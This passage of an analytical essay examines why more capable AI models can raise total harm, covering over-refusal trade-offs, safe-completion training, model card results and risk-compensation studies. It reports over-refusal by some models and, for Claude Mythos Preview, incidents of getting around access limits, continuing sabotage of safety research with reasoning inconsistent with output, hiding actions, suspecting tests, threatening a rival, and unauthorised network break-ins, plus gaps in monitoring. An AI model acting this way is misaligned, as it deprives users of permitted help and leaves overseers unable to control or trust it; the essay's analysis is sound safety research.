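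False positives can explain the rise only if the newer model triggered more of them, since equal numbers would cancel out in a comparison. It may well have, because it refuses less often and a refusal contains nothing to flag. Suppose the test wrongly flags 10% of answers that aren't refusals, and a model goes from answering 20% of requests to answering 60%. The measured violation rate would rise from 2% to 6% even if every answer were acceptable.

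But Google doesn't say what share of the flags were false. It also gives only the changes in violation rates, not the rates themselves. A rise of 8.7 points could take the rate from 1% to 9.7%, nearly ten times as high, or from 30% to 38.7%.

Other tests by Google were more reassuring. Evaluators outside the development team, using requests that the developers hadn't seen, found that the model was about as safe as 2.0 Flash, though the model card gives no figures. Nobody outside Google had checked this when the company wrote its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), because its external testers had worked only on the more capable Pro models. Gemini 2.5 Flash probably did produce more content that Google's rules forbid, most of it fairly mild. The evidence doesn't show whether anyone was harmed.

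### One threshold, two kinds of error

Suppose a model gives every request a score for how harmful it looks, and refuses those that score above a threshold t. Harmless requests have scores that follow a bell curve centred on 0, and harmful ones follow a bell curve centred on d, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then

share of harmless requests refused = 1 − Φ(t)

share of harmful requests answered = Φ(t − d)

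where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Raising the threshold reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. To reduce both, the developer has to increase d, which measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart.

| Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered if d = 3 | Harmful requests answered if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
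| 5% | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 17.2% | 2.6% |

With d at 3, cutting needless refusals from 10% to 5% doubles the share of harmful requests the model answers. But if the developer also raises d to 4, the model can needlessly refuse only 2% of the time and still answer fewer harmful requests than it did when d was 3 and needless refusals were at 10%.

An average can easily hide the doubling. Suppose a million requests arrive, 1 in 1,000 of them is harmful, and d stays at 3.

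| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 99,900 | 49,950 |
| Harmful requests answered | 43 | 88 |
| All requests handled correctly | 90.0% | 95.0% |

The looser threshold looks like a clear improvement because almost all the requests in the average are harmless. If half the requests were harmful, as they might be in a test set, the average would rise only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Developers therefore need to report the two error rates separately.

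Someone still has to decide how to weigh needless refusals against harmful answers. The looser threshold avoids about 1,100 needless refusals for each extra harmful answer. That is a good trade if the harmful answers are tasteless stories but a terrible one if they help someone build a weapon, so a sensible developer would set different thresholds for different subjects. Google's claim that its violations weren't egregious therefore matters, but it would be more useful with a count of violations by severity.

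The right threshold also depends on who is asking. If 1 in 10 requests from a group of users were harmful, the same change would avoid only about ten needless refusals per extra harmful answer. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that it can make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

### How closely the two errors moved together

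Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between how often a model refused harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones was 0.89. It would be 1 if the models differed only in their refusal thresholds. Most of the difference in safety between models of that period therefore came with a difference in over-refusal.

Successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 show the trade-off within one model family. The first version tested refused 57.4% of the hard harmless requests, the second 38.4%, and the third 12.7%. The third was also less safe, refusing only 62% of the harmful requests.

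Cui and colleagues also instructed individual models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5's refusal rate then rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful requests and about 55 on harmless ones. Mistral's largest model did better, with increases of about 20 points on harmful requests and only about 10 on harmless ones.

The correlation did not always hold, though. The GPT-4 models were much safer than the last version of GPT-3.5 but refused about as few harmless requests.

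### Training for a safe answer instead of a refusal

A model can give partial help instead of fully answering or refusing. A biology question, for example, may be safe to answer in outline but dangerous to answer in full detail. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such partial answers. The method, called safe-completion training, focuses on whether the answer is safe. Earlier training had focused on whether the model should refuse the request, which often meant guessing the user's intent.

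The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each answer by

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes offering a useful alternative when the model can't do what the user asked. These invented scores for one borderline request show the effect.

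| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous details | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General answer without the details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

The general answer easily beats both a bare refusal and a dangerous answer. But as the last row shows, multiplying the scores means a slightly unsafe answer can win if it is helpful enough. The method's strictness therefore depends on the safety scores given to borderline answers.

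To test safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a small model that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users and had an AI grade the answers. The safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe when the request was plainly harmless or plainly malicious, except that it broke the rules a little more often on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. OpenAI thinks these extra failures were probably mild. The safe-completion version was also slightly more helpful on harmless requests.

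Human reviewers broadly agreed with the AI grader. On 2,000 requests related to wrongdoing, they judged 90% of the safe-completion version's answers safe, compared with 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI had also loosened its rules on wrongdoing to allow more general information, but the reviewers didn't see those rules, so a looser definition of "safe" can't explain their ratings.

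GPT-5's reasoning version also had less severe failures than o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. On 620 requests related to biological risks, the AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also more capable in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

The evidence is strongest for requests with unclear intent, but the largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious requests, where a bare refusal gets the lowest mark by definition. A model can therefore score higher on these requests just by refusing more constructively, which has some value but doesn't reduce over-refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) focuses on this narrower goal, keeping the model's decision to refuse while making its refusals more informative.

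### Results from newer models

Google has since started to report needless refusals alongside safety violations. The changes below, in percentage points, come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) and its cards for *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). Lower is better in every column.

| Comparison | Violations, text | Violations, images | Needless refusals |
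|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | −2.3 | −10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash with 3 Flash | −3.9 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | 0 | +0.84 |

Gemini 3 Flash, the direct successor to 2.5 Flash, improved on both safety and refusals, so its developers must have done more than move the refusal threshold. The small changes in the last row could be noise. Google keeps revising its tests, so adding up the rows wouldn't show how much the models have improved since 2.5 Flash.

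OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or add unnecessary warnings. OpenAI built the main safety test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the test doesn't measure how often Astra fails in ordinary use. OpenAI says that in separate adversarial tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

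Results from Anthropic are more mixed. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests of its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, very rarely refused harmless prompts about Anthropic's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, but Anthropic found that some of their responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely fixed this by changing the standing instructions in its own app, but that change wouldn't protect people who use the model through another company's product.

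Fable 5 also shows that an average can hide over-refusal. Anthropic added separate safeguards that pass requests on some sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It said it had set them cautiously and they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate was far higher for some users. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 also refused about 35% of the long professional tasks in another test, where the safeguards mistook science questions for dangerous ones.

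Users still got an answer from the older model, so they lost less than they would have from an outright refusal. But biologists and security staff lost access to the better model for much of their work. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it said that the new model's safeguards blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch, but that the company was still keeping a wider safety margin because the new model was more capable of cyberattacks.

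## Claude Mythos Preview, better behaved and riskier

A more capable model can do more harm through its own actions even if it misbehaves less often. Anthropic said this in April 2026 about its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The *System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's best-aligned release "on essentially every dimension we can measure", but says it probably poses "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any model the company had released. A model is aligned to the extent that it behaves as its developer intends. Alignment-related risk is the danger from a model's own unwanted actions, not from people misusing it.

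Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. The company did not release the model to the public. In April, it offered the model to a small number of organisations that maintain important software, for defensive cybersecurity only.

### Better scores, with exceptions

In Anthropic's broadest test, one AI model plays the user and sets up about 1,150 kinds of situation, many designed to provoke bad behaviour, and another scores the tested model's responses. Mythos Preview did better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on nearly all the safety measures. Attempts to misuse it succeeded less than half as often, and it didn't refuse harmless requests any more often. Deceptive behaviour also fell by more than half.

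Another test gave the model a difficult task under time pressure, with nobody to ask for guidance and a temptation to disrupt other people's work. The final version did something destructive 0.3% of the time and gave up too easily another 0.5%. Both rates were lower than for any earlier model tested.

Anthropic also took real coding sessions in which a model had behaved destructively, cut them off just before the destructive behavior, and had Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 each take the next step. Mythos Preview was less destructive, but how much less depended heavily on which model the original session came from.

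Mythos Preview behaved worse than earlier models on some tests. Outside testers gave models unfinished work in which an AI had already started to undermine safety research. An earlier version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output was inconsistent with its private reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview never started such sabotage unprompted. In a simulated business competition, an earlier version was more aggressive than its predecessors and threatened to cut off a rival's supplies to control the rival's prices.

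The model may have scored well partly because it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic examined its internal activity and found signs that it had privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test. The company hadn't applied the method to earlier models, so there is no baseline for judging whether such suspicion explains any of the improvement.

### Three reasons for more risk

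Anthropic explains how both claims could be true by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, whose extra care can be outweighed by the danger of harder climbs. It gives three reasons why the same may be true of a more capable model, and each affects at least one term in the formula for expected harm.

| Anthropic's reason | Effect in the formula |
|---|---|
| The model can do more damage when it misbehaves or misunderstands a request | Severity rises |
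| It often uses methods that an average user would find hard to follow | Catch rate falls |
| It works well with more autonomy and wider permissions, so users have less reason to watch it | Exposure rises and catch rate falls |

The first reason has the most direct evidence. Mythos Preview was the first leading model to complete a simulated corporate network attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulation lacked many defences that real networks have, but a model with these skills can get past more restrictions than its predecessors could.

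Modest changes in several factors can together make a better-behaved model riskier. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often, but reviewers catch 85% of its errors instead of 90%, and each uncaught error does twice as much harm. The share of errors that get through rises from 10% to 15%, so expected harm per use is 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5 times what it was. If people also use the model more, total expected harm rises further.

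Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separately assesses how likely the model is to attempt something seriously harmful and how likely an attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. These likelihoods correspond roughly to the error rate and one minus the catch rate. Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models", but acknowledged that such ratings involve judgement.

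### A few dozen incidents

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while its staff were using the model. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved earlier versions. The model was generally trying to complete an assigned task, but did so recklessly, for example by getting around limits on its access. In rare cases it also seemed to hide what it had done. Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing a hidden goal of its own.

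The company's automated monitoring gave upper limits for how often several kinds of misbehaviour occurred, mostly in earlier versions.

| Behaviour | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| Trying to get around restrictions | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of completions |
| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% of completions |
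| Unauthorised transfer of data | Under 0.0002% of completions |
| Clear cover-ups | Under one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others because a completion is a single output from the model, while a transcript covers a whole session and may contain many completions. If a long session has 200 completions and one completion in 10,000 includes an attempt to get around restrictions, about 2% of such sessions will include one. Someone who runs several long sessions a day could expect to see an attempt within weeks.

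It's less clear why the number of incidents rose. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to slightly worse behaviour in earlier versions of the model. But it says that every version it used looked less risky than Opus 4.6 on tests that isolate a model's tendencies. If the early versions did behave worse than Opus 4.6, those tests didn't detect it. Anthropic had also improved its monitoring since Opus 4.6, so it may have caught incidents it would previously have missed. The incidents are therefore better evidence that the model's failures could be serious than that wider use caused more failures.

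### How rare failures add up

If exactly one session in a million includes a serious cover-up, the number of cases depends on how much people use the model.

| Sessions per month | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 100 | Almost certain |

If the developer then made cover-ups ten times rarer, 100 million sessions a month would still produce ten cover-ups, ten times as many as the worse model produced in a million sessions.

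Numbers this large are realistic. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search found four incidents, or about one per 120 million transcripts. All four happened in cybersecurity tests in which the model had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

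An earlier scan had covered only the roughly 141,000 test transcripts in which Anthropic thought the model could have reached the internet. It found three of the four incidents, or one per 47,000. That is about 2,500 times the rate across all 481 million transcripts, because most of those showed no sign of internet access and so gave the model little opportunity to break into anything. A company that plans to give a model more internet access should pay more attention to the higher rate. Neither rate applies directly to ordinary use, since the models were doing hacking exercises without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

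### What the early tests missed

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely as an agent, a step it had not taken with earlier models. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments, found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and recommended going ahead. Anthropic later acknowledged that these tests had missed the most concerning behaviour, which appeared only when staff used the model under monitoring.

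Part of the problem was the number of trials. Anthropic's full behavioural audit had 2,300 sessions. A test of that size has only about a 21% chance of finding a behaviour that occurs in one session in 10,000. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 sessions, or about 3 million if the behaviour occurs in one session in a million.

Testers can do better than this by choosing situations especially likely to provoke bad behaviour, but they have to know which situations those are. The worst failures tended to occur in long sessions on computers connected to a network, which Anthropic had difficulty imitating in its automated tests. The 24-hour limit also encouraged testers to look for blatant failures, and because only a small group had access, the model encountered less variety than it later would in use.

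Anthropic has since added tests that use real coding tools and start from sessions in which a model behaved badly. These should be better at detecting the failures Anthropic already knows about. But as the company points out, a new model that behaved equally badly in different situations would look safer than it was.

### How trust reduces supervision

Anthropic says Mythos Preview's reliability led its staff to use it broadly, often with wider permissions and less frequent human interaction than earlier models. Giving a human colleague more freedom after good work is sensible, but when a model's serious failures are rare, one person's experience with it provides little evidence about how rare they are.

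Someone who has seen n sessions without a serious failure can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 300 good sessions, that limit is 1%. If the true rate is one in 10,000, about 97% of users will get through 300 sessions without seeing a failure. They can't distinguish this model from one that fails once in a million sessions, and both will seem trustworthy enough to run unsupervised. The record also comes from tasks the user was willing to give the model while checking its work, so it is even weaker evidence of how the model will behave with wider permissions.

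This decision is unusually explicit with coding agents, because a user can either approve each action or let the agent proceed automatically. Suppose users who approve actions by hand catch 60% of harmful ones, while automatic safeguards catch 30%. If the share of automatically approved work rises from 20% to 40%, the overall catch rate falls from 54% to 48%, and 13% more harmful actions go uncaught even though the model hasn't changed.

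Automatic approval isn't always worse, because a user who has clicked "approve" hundreds of times may no longer read the requests. Software that blocks dangerous actions could then catch more than the user does. Anthropic says Claude Code's auto mode, which blocks some actions, appears to substantially reduce the risk of reckless behaviour but won't eliminate it.

Developers also rely on past performance. In its risk update, Anthropic treats the lack of warning signs in earlier models as some evidence that Mythos Preview has no dangerous goals. It gives this argument less weight than before because the jump in capability was unusually large, which seems right. Anthropic also expects companies would routinely let models as capable as its own research scientists do important technical work with very little oversight. If so, oversight will tend to decline as models improve unless someone deliberately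 maintains it.

### Is exposure a free choice?

The mountain-guide comparison can suggest that people could simply choose to avoid the added danger. A client can always ask an experienced guide to take an easy route, where the guide's greater care makes the climb safer. Similarly, Mythos Preview would probably do less harm than Opus 4.6 if people gave it only the same tasks and permissions and checked it as carefully. The extra risk would then come from people choosing to use it more ambitiously.

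This is partly true, and Anthropic's restricted release shows that a developer can limit exposure. But a company that uses a better model only in the ways it used the old one gives up much of the benefit. It may also worry that competitors won't show the same restraint. Anthropic says that greater capability gives users a natural incentive to supervise less.

Greater capability can also raise the risk when exposure stays the same. On the same task, Mythos Preview may be able to get around a restriction that would have stopped Opus 4.6. Its better behavior therefore makes it safer on that task only if users can be sure it will stay within its restrictions.

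The people a model puts at risk may never have agreed to that risk. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the later model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, who had no say in the test conditions. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards, so the rate of about one in five is weak evidence about ordinary use.

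### Reasons to think the risk was small

The model's risk could be higher than before and still be very small. Anthropic changed the training in response to the incidents and reported that the final version had shown no misbehaviour as severe as those incidents and no clear cover-ups. The final version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. It also had less time to misbehave, since Anthropic published the system card six weeks after staff began using the first version. Because the severe misbehaviour was rare, its absence over such a short period is only weak evidence of improvement.

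Anthropic's better monitoring should also have helped, and the company added further controls after finding unauthorised data transfers. But Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think these posed a significant safety risk with Mythos Preview, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

The restricted release greatly reduced exposure outside Anthropic but did little to reduce it inside the company, where staff used the model heavily and a serious failure could affect the training or safety testing of later models. Anthropic urged its partners not to use the model where reckless actions could do harm that would be hard to reverse. It restricted the release largely because of the model's hacking abilities, so the restriction isn't evidence that the company thought the alignment risk too high for a public release.

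### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The relevant part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, so the change wasn't a new verdict on Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's explanation that its arguments implied a very low risk, but that it chose "low" because of increased uncertainty. The change seems to reflect lower confidence in the assessment more than any particular discovery.

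The August report divides risk into the probability of misaligned behaviour, the expected harm if it occurs, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. These are close to the error rate, the severity and one minus the catch rate. Mowshowitz accepts that this breakdown is true by definition but doubts its usefulness, because nobody knows how to measure the parts. The formula for expected harm has the same limitation. Without measurements, it can show which changes would raise the risk but not how large the risk is.

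Mowshowitz agrees with the "low" rating but not with some of the reasoning. Anthropic considers eight specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and Mowshowitz objects that ruling these out doesn't rule out others. He also doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would detect a serious problem, since it failed to detect that models had internet access in about 141,000 test runs. One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only after identifying more transcripts in August. That incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, so such failures aren't confined to the most capable models.

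Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins and the British incident partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It says earlier system cards had described both behaviours. The models still had these weaknesses even though their average behaviour had improved.

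In October, the independent evaluator METR published its assessment of Anthropic's argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to alignment training or safeguards. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

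If they are right, the main protection will weaken as models become more capable. Alignment training or safeguards would then have to improve to keep the risk from rising, and a better score on alignment tests wouldn't by itself show that they had improved enough.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions didn't change.

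## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In all eight cases, a score improved while something the score did not measure got worse. For each case, the table shows which term of the harm formula got worse and what kind of evidence there is that it did.

| Case | Score that improved | Term that got worse | Type of evidence | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | Algorithm's accuracy | Catch rate | Randomised experiment | Measured as wrong decisions on test cases; no clear change |
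| Reviewers with AI help | Accuracy where the model was right | Catch rate | Comparison of groups, possibly not random | Measured as wrong answers on test cases; little change |
| Drivers | How far the car drives without help | Catch rate | Observational studies, crash investigations | Inferred |
| Doctors | Growths found with the detector on | Detection with the tool off, which the formula leaves out | Before-and-after comparison | Inferred |
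| GPT-4o update | Users' preference | Error rate | Developer's statement | Inferred |
| Accuracy scores | Right answers | Error rate | Tests of models, mathematical argument | Inferred |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Following instructions | Error rate | Developer's automated tests | Inferred |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Rate of bad actions | Severity, exposure and catch rate | Developer's statement and argument | Inferred |

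None of the research behind the eight cases measured total harm in real use and found that a better model had increased it. The experiments with recruiters and reviewers counted wrong decisions, but these were made on test cases and hurt nobody. In the other six cases, the idea that total harm rose, or could rise, is an inference from one or two terms. The Swedish breast-screening trial came closer to measuring the results of real use, and those results improved.

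The cases also differ in what "better" means. The GPT-4o update, the models that guess and Gemini 2.5 Flash all gave more bad answers of some kind, so they were better on one measure and worse on another. There is little direct evidence for the more surprising claim that a model can improve in every respect and still make the deployed system less safe. The studies of reviewers, drivers and doctors mostly compared people with and without AI, not people with better and worse AI. Dell'Acqua did vary the quality of the algorithm, and recruiters' accuracy barely changed.

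### Which problems fade as models improve

Reduced checking is the problem most likely to fade, because a model can become so reliable that nobody needs to check it. How reliable is that? Suppose an upgrade multiplies the number of uses by k and the average severity of an uncaught error by m, and people stop checking altogether. Total harm still falls if

e₁ < e₀ × (1 − c₀) / (k × m)

where e₀ and c₀ are the old error rate and catch rate, and e₁ is the new error rate. In the worked example at the start, the limit was 1% with use and severity unchanged. If use triples and severity doubles, it falls to 0.17%.

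The same limit applies when errors become harder to see, but it is then harder to tell whether a model has reached it, because graders can count only the errors they find. If a model errs in 5% of uses and graders miss 90% of those errors, its measured error rate will be 0.5%, and its developer may decide that checks are unnecessary.

Lost skill causes harm when the AI is unavailable or is given a case it can't handle, so making the AI more accurate doesn't remove the problem. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial offers some reassurance that people can regain lost skills.

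More training won't fix a score that rewards the wrong thing. Training harder on users' approval produces more flattery, and training harder on accuracy alone produces more guessing. But this is probably the easiest problem to fix once somebody notices it. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, and Gemini 3 Flash improved on both safety and needless refusals.

Greater capability tends to come with wider use and bigger single failures, even in a model that needs no checking. Waymo's cars have no driver whose attention can lapse, but each extra ride is another chance of a crash, and one software fault could affect many cars at once. Whether wider use adds to total harm depends on what it replaces. Waymo's figures suggest that its rides replace more dangerous ones, in which case more rides mean fewer crashes overall. An AI agent that breaks into another organisation's network probably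 adds to total harm, because it is unlikely to have replaced an employee who did so more often.

### What experiments show on average

Experiments on older kinds of automation suggest that people get worse at coping with failures as machines take over more of the work. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a task or takes over later stages of it. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Onnasch and colleagues calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and several outcomes.

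| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | −0.34 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

The pattern was stronger in experiments comparing systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose the action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with performance while the automation worked and −0.90 with performance after it broke down. This could matter for driver assistance and AI agents, which both choose actions, but the −0.90 appears to come from only two experiments.

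A rank correlation shows how consistently two things go together but not how large the effect is, so nobody can use these results to work out how often automation would have to fail before the losses outweighed the gains. The results also concern how much the automation does rather than how accurate it is, and most participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict how people will perform with complex systems at work. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that findings on partly automated driving are mixed too.

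Two larger reviews cover people working with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) analysed 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Both reviews report Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

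| People with AI, compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| AI alone, where the AI was better | −0.54 | – |
| People alone, where people were better | +0.46 | – |

AI usually helps people do better than they would alone, but when the AI is the stronger of the two, the pair usually does worse than the AI by itself. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, while people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

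The 2024 results also suggest what happens as AI improves. Where people were better than the AI, its help raised their performance by 0.46. Where the AI was better, its help raised their performance by 0.74, which closed about 58% of the 1.28 gap and left them 0.54 short of the AI alone. People therefore gained more from the stronger AI, which is the opposite of what one would expect if better AI usually made the combination worse. The comparison is rough because the two groups of experiments involved different tasks.

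Some evidence suggests that the loss compared with AI alone isn't inevitable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 review found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. But the loss reappeared in the 2026 review, so the earlier result probably wasn't the start of a lasting improvement. The 2026 figure comes from only 171 results, since few experiments tested the AI alone.

The design of the experiments may also exaggerate the loss. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review and found that only ten had conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, people and AI together scored 0.12 above the better of the two working alone, and without it they scored 0.17 below. Neither result is clearly different from zero, and no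 study varied the feedback within the same experiment, so the benefit of feedback is more a promising idea than a finding. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Outside the laboratory, reviewers may never learn that an answer they approved was wrong.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* concludes from such results that the main danger has changed, from people trusting a faulty AI to people overriding a good one. That may be true of average accuracy, but none of these reviews measured harm. The 2026 review averages results for speed, accuracy and creative quality on a single scale, and that average could rise while rare disasters became more common.

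### Do people use up the safety they gain?

Economists and road-safety researchers have argued over a similar question for 50 years. Hedlund describes risk compensation as the theory that people "use up" added safety through riskier actions. The economist Sam Peltzman claimed in 1975 that this had happened with American car-safety rules. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required devices, but Peltzman concluded that changes in behaviour had cancelled almost all of this benefit. He found fewer deaths inside cars, but more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

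Most later studies found a smaller offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the safety devices' direct benefits seemed to far outweigh it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts saved lives, though significantly fewer than the government had estimated, and found no significant sign that drivers compensated by driving less carefully.

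Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, extended that analysis to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which should have risen if belts made drivers reckless, did not rise in most of the analyses, although they did in some that gave more weight to populous states. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* found no clear sign that wearing a helmet leads cyclists to take more risks.

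The main result on the other side comes from Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They took this as a sign that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips, but they didn't observe how fast anyone drove. Only 32 accidents in the sample involved even a possible injury, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

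Two of the same researchers have since found a clear benefit from newer technology. *AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) studied cars registered in Texas between 2010 and 2018, using differences in when versions of the same car model got driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking, adaptive cruise control and lane-departure warnings. The features reduced accidents by 11 to 14% and fatal single-vehicle accidents by about a third. These figures include any change in how people drove, so any riskier driving didn't cancel the benefit.

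The size of an offset can be written as

offset = (actual harm − expected harm) / (old harm − expected harm)

where expected harm is what would have occurred if people had behaved as before. Peltzman's claim amounts to an offset of about 100%, and most later estimates are much lower. In Lijo's model of a worker checking AI drafts, the offset is exactly 100% until checking stops being worthwhile. In the example at the start, with reviewers whose catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, it was 133%, because uncaught errors per use should have fallen from 1.0% to 0.4% but rose to 1.2%.

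There are two reasons to expect larger offsets with supervised AI than with seat belts. Drivers who take risks may be hurt themselves, while a reviewer who approves a wrong answer often loses nothing. A seat belt also works whether or not the driver is paying attention, while the safety of supervised AI depends partly on the reviewer's attention.

Cars contain both kinds of technology. Automatic emergency braking acts only when the driver has failed to. MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* reports that the effectiveness of this braking rose from 46% in cars from 2015–2017 to 52% in cars from 2021–2023. If the two groups of cars are otherwise comparable, the newer systems leave about 11% fewer of the relevant crashes. With partial automation, the car drives and the person has to catch its mistakes. IIHS compared cars that had partial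 automation with cars that had only crash-avoidance features and found no further reduction in crashes.

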